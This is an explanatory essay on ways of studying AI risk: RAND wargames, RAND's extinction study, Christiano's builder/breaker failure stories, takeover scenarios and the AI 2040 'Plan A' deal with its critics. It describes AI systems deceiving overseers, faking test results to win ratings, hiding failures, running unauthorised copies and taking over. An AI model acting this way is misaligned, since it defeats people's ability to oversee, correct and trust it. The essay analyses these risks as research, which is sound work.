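RAND's exercises last two hours and require no preparation, so they are easy to repeat with different people. Smith and colleagues report on one called Robot Insurgency, whose players act as the Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the President on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack through vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

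RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The participant figures add up to 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials attended the same session.

In all four sessions, the response depended on whom the players blamed. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation with China in places such as the Taiwan Strait if China was behind the attack, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was. Because they could hardly do both, they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of vulnerable machines.

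Players naturally wanted to know the attacker's identity, because the designers withheld it in the first turn. The clash between the responses is more informative, because it gives a government a reason to invest early in the ability to trace such attacks, before one happens. The designers also wrote the second turn in advance, so nothing the players do in the first can prevent it. The sessions can show what officials would want to know and have ready, but not whether their response would work. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between sessions, and leave judgements about the best policies until a single scenario has been run enough times.

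Players' requests also depend on the crisis. After Robot Insurgency, they included ways to shut down particular machines. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a scenario called Viral Uplift, after which the requests included biological surveillance and early warning. Players in both scenarios asked for better ways to find out what was happening. Meeting a need that recurs in two different crises is probably a safer investment than meeting one that recurs in four runs of the same crisis.

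Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total number of runs in the hundreds. Officials outside the United States have also taken part. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. These groups were much more like the people who would handle a real crisis than the groups in three of the four Robot Insurgency sessions, who were mostly analysts.

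### Language models as players

Girven's 52 runs average fewer than six per scenario. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could play far more runs. *Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, describes open-ended wargames as those where players state their moves in ordinary language and adjudicators propose what happens. A language model can attempt to act as either player or adjudicator.

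In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, has built a platform called Snow Globe on which language models play such games. It works with different models and can also assist human players. According to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, In-Q-Tel and the CIA have used games to let intelligence officers try out AI assistants and report what works. The officers can learn from these games even if the models play quite unlike people. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* distinguishes educational games of this kind from analytical ones, and accepts that people can learn from an AI opponent.

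Analytical games need more from the models, because the analyst wants to know what people would do. Suppose human teams would invade Taiwan in 20% of runs of a game, and a model in the same roles does so in 40%. After 1,000 runs with the model, the margin of error is about three percentage points, but the estimate is still about 20 points too high for human teams. More runs would narrow the margin without correcting that error. Analysts can find the error by having people and models play the same game from the same briefing, and by repeating the comparison when the model changes.

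If one model plays every role, the exercise also loses some of what opposing players contributed. The organisers can give each copy of the model its own goals and secrets, so the copy playing China won't know about the cyberattack. But all the copies may share blind spots, much as a lone author's characters do.

Thousands of games are more useful for comparing rules. Organisers could replay the game with the worried Chinese government from many starting dates and see whether an earlier start helps. If the result changes a lot, the outcome probably depends on the date, and organisers could check this in a few sessions with people. Models may also play the AI better than people can, at least in keeping up with many conversations at once. But a model in that role might be imitating stories about rogue AI, including *AI 2027*.

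### Why the outcomes are not frequencies

All of the AI Futures Project's 30 or more runs of the game included a cyberattack. If one run in ten normally had no cyberattack, 30 runs in a row would all include one only about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). Assuming the runs are independent, this is fairly good evidence that cyberattacks are very common in the game. It is much weaker evidence about the real world, because every run that starts in April 2027 of the scenario starts after China has stolen an AI.

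Even a perfect game would only show what might follow from its starting state. Suppose that state has a 20% chance of occurring, and 90% of runs from it end in superintelligence. This gives an 18% chance of reaching superintelligence by that route. The games contain no information about the other 80% of futures, in which the starting state never occurs.

The rules can also determine the outcome. In Adler's session, AI ability rose at the pace described in *AI 2027* unless the players managed to interfere, so superintelligence was the default. Most runs end with superintelligence, but this is therefore weak evidence that it will arrive soon. *AI 2027* drew on the exercises, and the exercises take their starting state and speed from *AI 2027*, so their agreement is not independent support for either.

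The runs aren't fully independent either. People who spend an afternoon playing out an AI takeoff are likely to take the idea seriously already, and allai.events recommends that they read *AI 2027* first. A facilitator may also make similar rulings from one session to the next. A player quoted in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, who had tried two such games, wished for accurate responses to players' creative strategies but felt that the results were limited by the time the game master had to make quick decisions. If the facilitator in the invented turn had given the cyberattack a two-in-three chance, it would have needed a roll of four or less, and the five would still have failed. With a five-in-six chance, the same roll would have destroyed the stolen copy.

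## Can a scenario refute a claim about what AI could or could not do?

Game results are weak evidence about how often something will happen, but some claims don't depend on frequency. A claim that AI could never do a certain thing is false if there is a single sound case in which it does. To test such a claim, a critic states it in general form, finds the case most damaging to it and checks each step. If the case is sound, the claim has to be revised or dropped.

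An AI with an email account and a budget could hire a courier to move a parcel. This scenario undermines the claim that an AI without a body can't affect the physical world. It requires that people accept jobs from clients they have never met, which they already do, and that the AI's owners let it spend money. A defender might then narrow the claim to "an AI with no money, no machines to control and no one to talk to can't affect the physical world". This claim is much weaker but more useful, because it specifies the restrictions that somebody has to maintain. A defender can also keep adding exceptions until the claim is only that an AI can't affect the physical world when it has no way to do so, which is true by definition and so can't be tested.

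### RAND's extinction study

RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested the claim that nobody could come up with a scenario in which AI conclusively threatens human extinction. Michael Vermeer's team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began as sceptics. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to kill them all. According to Vermeer's account in Scientific American, they asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

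Causing human extinction is far harder than causing a catastrophe. The review *Extinction of the human species* explains that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.

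The team examined three threats that people commonly regard as existential. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion on each.

| Case | Conclusion | Effect on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | It survives |
| Pathogens | Unable to determine whether extinction is a likely risk, or to rule it out | Undecided |
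| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Potentially refuted |

The geoengineering case came closest to a counterexample, but if people could make the planet uninhabitable without AI, that only shows that humanity can become extinct, which nobody in this dispute denies. To refute a hypothesis about AI, the scenario also has to show an AI causing the extinction. Vermeer's article goes further than the passages quoted from the report. It describes an AI that organises the effort and evades international monitoring, and it calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, while the report only declines to rule them out.

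According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the report treats two of the three ways in which AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons as serious risks. They fail as counterexamples only because some people would probably survive, so the verdict on nuclear weapons is not reassuring.

The team also listed four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

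- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, though he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The report, as quoted in The Sociable, is more careful about the first condition, finding extinction implausible without an actor who intends it "in the three scenarios examined in this study". Extending that finding to all scenarios would make it another universal claim that a counterexample could refute.

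Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI can be dangerous without any hostility to people, because it might seek resources or resist interference in order to achieve some other goal. They also stress that evidence for one step of a pathway does not support the other steps. Someone who proposes extinction as a side effect would still have to explain why the effect reaches isolated communities and why nobody there adapts.

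Vermeer recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. Most of these measures would help even if no AI were involved. He argues against halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. The study can't settle whether he is right about this, because it examined what is possible, while his argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much people value the benefits they would lose.

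### The Existential Risk Observatory's objection

The Existential Risk Observatory objected that an AI would not need to kill everyone in one catastrophe. Those who take power by force usually show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory argues that an AI in control could then cause human extinction by any means and over any period. It also points out that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to three methods.

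If an AI could gain control first, several of RAND's obstacles would shrink. It would no longer have to hide, and it could have people maintain its machines until robots were able to. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes about AI risk, records an optimistic argument that AI will become superintelligent before it can sustain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some humans would survive. This is a good objection to scenarios in which an AI attacks suddenly while it still needs power stations and people to run them, but it has little force against scenarios in which the AI keeps civilisation going.

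A commenter on the post replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy it could use. The commenter also thought the objection unfairly changed the standard, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, as past genocides show, and that an AI in lasting control would be in no hurry.

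The point about scope is a fair defence of RAND's three verdicts but a poor one of the hypothesis, which covered every scenario anyone could describe. The request for an example is also reasonable, because the Observatory's story begins after its hardest step. The Netherlands surrendered to a state whose army could occupy it, and most of its people survived the occupation. A complete counterexample would have to explain how an AI gets into a comparable position, why people never win back control, and what leads the AI to eliminate them.

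Some of the dispute is about which outcome matters. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any realistic way to regain influence over its future, as a separate outcome from extinction. It could happen gradually as people hand over more decisions, and they might remain alive and even prosper. A sound scenario of this kind would refute the claim that AI can't permanently take power from humanity, but it would not refute RAND's hypothesis. The Observatory has identified a class of routes to extinction that RAND did not examine, which is a good reason to be less reassured by RAND's study, but it has not yet described one of those routes from beginning to end.

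### Christiano's proposals and failure stories

Counterexamples can also test technical proposals. Paul Christiano, whose earlier catastrophe stories influenced Kokotajlo, works on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers want. *My research methodology* (Christiano 2021) describes his search for a training method that never produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, whatever neural networks turn out to learn. He proposes a method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces such an AI. If he succeeds, he repairs the method or looks for another. Two people can divide the work, with a "builder" who makes proposals and a "breaker" who tells the failure stories.

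Suppose a company wants an AI to design a computing cluster. The builder proposes training a model to predict what cameras and test results would show if the company followed a given plan. People rate the predicted results, and the AI searches for the plan they would rate highest.

The breaker first assumes that the model understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans will then have effects that the model can predict but no rater would notice. One such plan interferes with the tests so that they show a faster cluster than anyone could build. Faked results can look better than any real ones, so a search for the highest rating selects the plan that fakes them. The company ends up with an AI that deceives it, although nobody trained the AI to deceive.

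Christiano thought something like this was fairly likely eventually but far from certain. He rejected the method anyway, because the story contradicted nothing he knew about the world. The builder next proposes giving the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. The breaker then describes a case in which the model's knowledge is too complicated for the assistants to take apart, so they miss the interference as well.

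A third proposal is to use only models that people can understand, with help if necessary. In Christiano's first story against this proposal, an AI simulated the world atom by atom. He found the story inconsistent, since a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. In the revised story, the AI instead thinks in concepts unfamiliar to people, which causes much the same trouble without the inconsistency. Checking the details therefore refuted one version of the objection, but the proposal still faced the other.

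### Does so strict a standard reject everything?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised this worry in a comment on Christiano's post. Developers can't fully control what an AI learns, so a breaker can always say that it learned something that goes wrong in an untested situation. Christiano replied that this is only the start of a story. The breaker has to say what the AI learned, why it performed well in training and why it later does something terrible, and the story fails if these details contradict each other. He conceded that deciding when a story has enough detail takes judgement, and Shah wasn't sure he could apply the method himself.

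Some methods would pass easily, such as one that produces an AI too weak to do anything. Christiano therefore also requires a method to be competitive, meaning that the resulting AI is about as useful as one trained without the precautions. A reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest based on this approach, asked to see a strategy that escapes every counterexample and fails only because it sacrifices too much capability. This was a good request, because if nothing could pass, researchers would learn nothing from a rejection about the particular method they had proposed.

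The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, ran the contest on ways of getting an AI to report what it knows. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the centre evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. The centre planned to publish the proposals along with counterexamples to them, so a proposal could apparently win a prize even if it had a known counterexample. Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If the search failed, he expected it to turn up simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable, which other researchers could then work on.

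Christiano and RAND place the burden of proof on opposite sides. He treats a failure story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't, whereas only a conclusive threat could refute RAND's hypothesis. The pathogen case, which RAND could neither establish nor rule out, would count as a counterexample under Christiano's rule. His rule makes sense for research on paper, where wrongly rejecting a method means some extra work. It is much less useful for choosing the method least likely to fail when all of them have failure stories. For that purpose, Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* lets the builder argue that a method will probably work, so an improbable counterexample is no longer enough to defeat it.

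The difference matters for the proposal to have AI systems do alignment research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if the AI researchers are not trying to sabotage the work. If this is right, it refutes the claim that the plan is safe as long as nobody sabotages it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* also finds several kinds of failure plausible but concludes that people have "a real shot" at succeeding. Both can be correct, because a plan can have a serious chance of both success and failure.

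Others reject the search for failure stories altogether. *Nicholas Decker in Hell* quotes an argument that alignment should work like aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of crashes and fix each cause as they find it. They also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for warning signs. This works in aviation because the industry survives the first crash and can learn from it. In Christiano's cluster story, the AI interferes with the tests, so the engineers see good results until it is too late. Whether the aviation approach is enough for AI depends largely on whether dangerous failures first appear in small, visible forms.

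### What takeover stories prove

People who hear that AI might take over or cause extinction tend to ask how that would happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a "notable lack" of step-by-step accounts of how current systems could lead to a catastrophic threat. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) addresses the question for a general audience and cautions that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

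A story about an AI takeover answers the claim that a takeover could not happen. It proves more when its writer grants more of the other side's assumptions. Longterm Wiki summarises a story that Christiano published in April 2021, in which AI systems largely pursue the goals they were trained on and society handles AI fairly competently. People still lose control, because the goals were badly specified and the systems have spread through the economy and the military. If that story is sound, it refutes the claim that only a reckless society could lose control of AI. A story in which every company and government is careless could not refute that claim, however realistic it was.

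Readers often conclude too much when a critic refutes one step of a scenario. Imagine a story in which an AI breaks into a bank, uses the money to rent computers, runs copies of itself on them and eventually takes over. A security specialist shows that the break-in would fail, and a reader concludes that AI takeover is impossible. But the AI might also earn the money, or persuade someone to give it some. Suppose we had given each of the three methods a 30% chance of working, independently of the others. Ruling out the break-in lowers the chance that at least one works from 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%, to 1 − 0.7^2, or 51%. The specialist's finding should therefore make the reader think takeover is only somewhat less likely.

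But if the specialist showed that nobody could run unauthorised copies of the AI without being caught, every version of the story would fail, because they all need the copies. Even then, other kinds of takeover might not need copies. An expert quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks humanity could lose power quickly, as in *AI 2027*, or gradually. Evidence against a fast takeoff makes the first possibility less likely but may not affect the second.

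People who tell takeover stories can make the opposite mistake. If they answer every step that fails with "then it would find another way", no criticism can count against their claim. They may say this because they think a superintelligence would be better than its critics at finding ways, but they would have to defend that argument separately, since a story with a failed step doesn't support it. If every version anyone tries fails at the same step, that is some evidence of a real obstacle.

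### What a failed search is worth

One sound counterexample refutes a universal claim. A failed search for counterexamples doesn't prove the claim, and how much it supports the claim depends on how likely the search was to find a counterexample if one existed.

Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a counterexample exists, and *d* the probability that the search would find an existing one. If the search fails, the probability that one exists becomes *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). For example, if *p* is 50%, a failed search lowers the probability to about 44% when *d* is 20%, and to about 9% when *d* is 90%.

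RAND's search was narrow in some ways. It assessed three methods separately and none of their four possible combinations, though RAND notes that a capable adversary might use several together. It also left out the slow routes that the Existential Risk Observatory has in mind. Finally, its human researchers were trying to anticipate an AI that might be much better than they are at finding such methods.

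But a search can cover a whole class of scenarios at once. RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons relies on limits that apply however an AI gains control of them. For example, the AI could launch only the 12,000 or so warheads that exist. The conclusion therefore covers plans that the team never thought of, but not plans in which an AI first builds a much larger arsenal or adds some other method.

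Christiano's method faces the same difficulty once nobody can find another failure story. At best, he expects convincing arguments that a training method is safe, along with years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, rather than a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a more recent goal of using an AI's internal structure to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, before it has failed even once. The researchers try never to assume that behaviour they haven't seen resembles what they have observed. An AI that fails on one input in 10,000 will pass 100 random tests about 99% of the time, and one that has learned to look good to its testers may pass every test.

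Scenario searches aren't even random samples, because people look first at the routes that come to mind. A team can roughly estimate *d* by trying its procedure on a similar claim that somebody else knows to be false. If the team misses the counterexample to that claim, its failure to find one to the original claim is only weak evidence that the original claim is true.

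## How does writing a scenario test a policy?

Scenario scrutiny, which the AI Futures Project proposed in October 2025, tests a policy by looking for a case in which it works. A supporter of the policy writes a plausible story in which governments or companies adopt it and the world is better off as a result. Even a one-page story is better than none. The group thinks many proposals for handling advanced AI fail this test because their supporters would get stuck partway through the story. The point where they get stuck shows which part of the proposal needs work.

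While writing, the supporter keeps asking "what happens next?", which makes it hard to skip from the policy's adoption to its benefits. The supporter also asks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. Real actors sometimes miss such actions because they don't know about them or fail to coordinate. The scenario can include these failures, but the supporter has to explain why they happen.

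Suppose two countries promise to stop training larger AI models. A country that cheats undetected gains 10, one that inspectors catch cheating loses 5, and one that keeps its promise gains nothing. If inspectors catch a cheating country with probability *q*, it gains 10(1 − *q*) − 5*q* on average, which is positive whenever *q* is below two-thirds. A story in which inspectors catch half of all cheating and both countries comply anyway is not in equilibrium, because either country could gain 2.5 on average by cheating. To fix the story, the writer can improve the inspections, increase the penalty or explain why these governments would comply anyway.

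### Weaknesses that a story can expose

Writing a scenario is a way to find out whether a policy proposal has substance, and some proposals have hardly any. A call for "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI sounds good, but its author may not have decided which countries take part or what they vote on. The AI Futures Project calls such phrases "applause lights", though it adds that a proposal can use them and still have substance.

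Other proposals rest on a bad analogy, as retraining programmes do if AI can also learn the jobs that people retrain for. Others state a goal but not its purpose. Many AI strategies, for example, aim to beat China to human-level AI. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom the group quotes, asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. It could attack Chinese AI projects with software, lobby the United Nations to ban them, sell China a licence, or just enjoy rapid growth until China caught up. These are very different policies, and all of them are compatible with the goal of winning the race. A supporter could answer that the leader would spend the year on safety research, but then the scenario has to show the leader slowing down while a rival gets closer.

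Optimistic assumptions are harder to spot because the writer may share them. The AI Futures Project suggests asking "what if?" at each stage. What if AI is much harder to align than expected, or the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator? What if progress takes longer, and China has time to build its own chip industry?

A policy can also be sound and still miss the main problem. For example, the group takes the *AI 2027* story and adds a law that makes AI developers strictly liable for harm. In the story, OpenBrain is using its Agent-4 system internally to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether the system is aligned, and its Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it continues, but it gives up its lead if it shuts the system down. The law may have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it has little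 effect on this choice, because losing its lead or control of the world would worry the company more than a lawsuit.

The group accepts two replies. The first is that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI is imagining a different future, in which courts still exist to award damages. The second is that the law can be worth having without solving every problem. Scenario scrutiny is most useful for plans that are supposed to solve all of them. For a smaller measure, the group suggests finding a scenario in which it makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the default story to reach it.

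If liability mattered in one future in five, and in those futures cut the chance of a disaster from 30% to 20%, it would lower the overall chance by two percentage points, which could easily justify a law. The *AI 2027* story could be one of the futures where liability doesn't matter. Liability's failure in that story is a reason not to rely on it alone, but not a reason to reject it.

### When the story changed the plan

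The group found an inconsistency in its own plan while writing *AI 2040*. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying the pause, and that much of this technology did not exist. The group therefore added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story.

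This also changed the authors' current priorities, because engineers have to finish the technology before the pause, so they need to start soon. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that getting it ready would take one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing Rodriguez's podcast interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware at less than ten billion dollars, with 0.1–1% added to the cost of each new data centre.

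A scenario's author can move a programme to an earlier date that engineers may not be able to meet. The newsletter writer Dave Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. In the scenario, governments go from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Writing the story revealed that the plan depends on verification, but only work on the technology can reveal whether it will be ready.

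### The deal in *AI 2040*

The group published *AI 2040: Plan A* on July 9, 2026, with Thomas Larsen as lead author. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the scenario and its supplements in detail. In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the president proposes a deal to China. The owners of large data centres and chip factories declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. All new training stops in the meantime, but people can still use existing models. Most other countries then join, forming the Consortium.

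Research and development restarts in 2030 under four principles:

- **Buy time.** Developers slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident about safety.
- **Total research transparency.** Companies make almost all of their AI research public, but their customers' use of AI stays private.
- **Diffuse AI broadly.** Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- **Reversibility.** If the deal fails, the world should return roughly to where it was before.

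To keep progress reversible, the Consortium steers companies towards improving AI with more computing power instead of better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. America and China also build their new data centres within easy reach of each other's forces, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. The scenario's name for this is *mutually assured compute destruction*, after the nuclear doctrine.

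AI matches the top human experts in every field by 2035. The Consortium holds it at about that level while researchers use it to work on alignment, and the careful move to superintelligence begins in 2040.

### What the authors recommend and what they predict

The AI Futures Project asks readers to treat the adoption of Plan A in the scenario as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. The scenario's authors think adoption is unlikely. Hamamoto reports that they individually put the chance at 3–15%, and Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. A wrong prediction about those effects would count against the plan. For example, if China could cheat without anyone noticing, the plan is worse than it looks.

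Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says the authors applied the rule by stipulating that America makes only good choices. Everyone else has to behave believably, which includes obstructing America when they have an incentive to. The authors therefore have to explain why China would accept the deal. They think China would share American fears about losing control of AI and disrupting society, and would also welcome an enforced tie because it is behind.

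Friedman objects that a stress test can't assume the political change the policy depends on. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would make the deal attractive in Beijing but hard to accept in Washington. Under the paper's rule, the scenario tests only Beijing's side of the deal.

The rule also treats adoption as something America does once, but a deal that begins in 2029 and is still needed in 2040 has to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. The authors consider this risk elsewhere. Friedman cites their estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, but the main story follows the path on which it holds.

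A separate supplement lists the plan's assumptions. In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Larsen (2026) discusses which ones the plan depends on. It doesn't depend on the restart happening in January 2030, because the countries could stay paused for longer. It matters more that they can eventually agree on whether thieves could steal a trained model. A lot also depends on computing power. The authors' best guess is that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself by doing AI research, would take six times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

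The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes an early reviewer, Andy Masley, who took no position on whether AI will progress extremely fast, be hard to align or readily replace human work. But he was surprised how hard it was to find holes in the conclusions if those assumptions hold and global governance is good. His review is some evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. As thezvi notes, people who don't expect superintelligence soon should not want Plan A.

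### The alternatives to Plan A

The scenario splits into five possible American responses in 2029. Greenblatt (2025), who co-wrote *AI 2040*, had used similar letters to label plans that differ in political will and lead time. He estimated the takeover risk at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E. For *AI 2040*, Eli Lifland compared the plans assuming that someone attempts each from early 2029. The takeoff figures in the table cover the period from the automation of coding to AI capable of taking over.

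| Plan | Main idea | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage China's projects and spend the lead on safety | About 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
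| D | Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Halt frontier development indefinitely | Not estimated | Not estimated | No separate estimate |

Lifland is unsure of the exact figures but confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C and D. He still puts the chance of a takeover under Plan A at more than one in four. Kokotajlo cites a lower risk, about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

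The comparison is uneven because only Plan A has a full-length story. Larsen says nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth, and would like to see scenarios for an indefinite halt, limits on the number of AI chips, a joint international project, and a plan that starts with domestic regulation. Some of these plans may have problems that a story would expose, and they may also have solutions that nobody has looked for yet.

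### Computing power that could be redirected

Tom Davidson is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but worries about what would happen if it broke down. As he explains in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the deal holds back progress on algorithms while computing power keeps growing, by about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, companies or governments could use all that computing power for AI research.

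By Davidson's figure, each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so by 2033 the explosion would be 5^2, or 25, times faster. By 2040, after four steps, it would be 5^4, or about 600, times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

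Using the low and high ends of Larsen's range gives a 2033 figure of between about six days and a month. The 2040 figure is harder to believe, because some experiments take longer than a day no matter how many chips a company has. But even a month would leave governments very little time to react, and any country that feared a rival was about to cheat would have a reason to cheat first.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if the deal breaks down, the data centres built after it should be destroyed, so that a new race would start from roughly the old position. This proposal is called mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson doubts that it would work, mainly because he doubts that the victim of a violation would choose to act. The victim would also have to detect the violation and destroy the data centres before the cheat could defend them or copy its AI elsewhere, and a delay of a few days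 at either stage could be too long.

Nuclear deterrence is supposed to work because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. Under Plan A, if America cheats and China responds by destroying American data centres, China can expect to lose its own. Both would then depend on chips they had kept in storage, and China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. Davidson in effect asked whether the victim of a violation would still want to punish it, and found that the victim may prefer to join the race.

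Hamamoto's account of the scenario makes the choice less one-sided, because in it China would lose its data centres in Canada even if it held back. Once the deal collapsed, America and Canada would try to seize them, and China would destroy them to keep them out of American hands. Friedman sees another danger in this arrangement, since data centres that a rival can easily seize or destroy may tempt a government to strike early, perhaps after a false alarm.

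Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. This has drawbacks too, because software leaks more easily, and a large model that reasons in readable text is probably safer than a smaller one whose reasoning nobody can read. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall. But governments that start by limiting chips can build more later, while reversing the opposite choice would mean destroying a hugely valuable industry. Larsen notes that Davidson's plan would be easier to enforce and suggests that someone write it as a scenario.

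### Planning too much in advance

Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy who works for an AI company, objected to planning so much in advance. The group quoted him at length and replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier argues that government strategies normally leave many options open, while Plan A is closer to a step-by-step guide to the whole economy. He prefers the trial and error that societies have always used, with precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons. He thinks people would understand AI much less well today if developers had paused at GPT-2, an early language model.

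The authors answer that their plan allows more trial and error. Companies and regulators would have about ten more years to experiment before superintelligence, and outside researchers could learn from the results because the research would be public. The authors agree that pausing at GPT-2 would have been too early, so they would let AI keep improving until it is about as capable as people can control. They also expect reality to diverge from the story, as it did from the plans for the Normandy landings.

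Krier wants to experiment with the rules themselves, while most of the experiments in Plan A take place within one set of rules. A commenter on the reply similarly argued that mandatory transparency may give policymakers more room to learn, but is a very big change to make at the start. It would also be hard to undo, since the authors themselves argue that nobody can recall an algorithm. The authors told another commenter that the plan doesn't depend on total transparency and that weaker versions would fit it.

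As with the aviation approach to safety, much depends on whether dangerous failures are visible early. Kokotajlo thinks a capable, misaligned AI might hide such failures until it no longer needed to, in which case ordinary trial and error would miss the most important ones.

Krier also fears that the plan would give governments tools for repression, because its inspections are meant to catch countries breaking the deal, not officials abusing their power. The authors reply that the American government already has strong powers over AI companies, and that transparency would let the public see how the government uses them. This is a better answer for America than for China, where the public has few ways to act on what it sees. Hamamoto reports that the group later softened its reply to Krier and withdrew two claims.

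### A full halt

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks Plan A doesn't go far enough. In a statement quoted by thezvi, he calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people who work on alignment with the help of AI to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that developers should back off from building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that they would be unlikely to listen. He sees the best hope for Plan A as the chance that it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

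*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes a halt in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the size of AI training runs and restrict dangerous research. People would keep the AI applications they already have, and the restrictions would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk.

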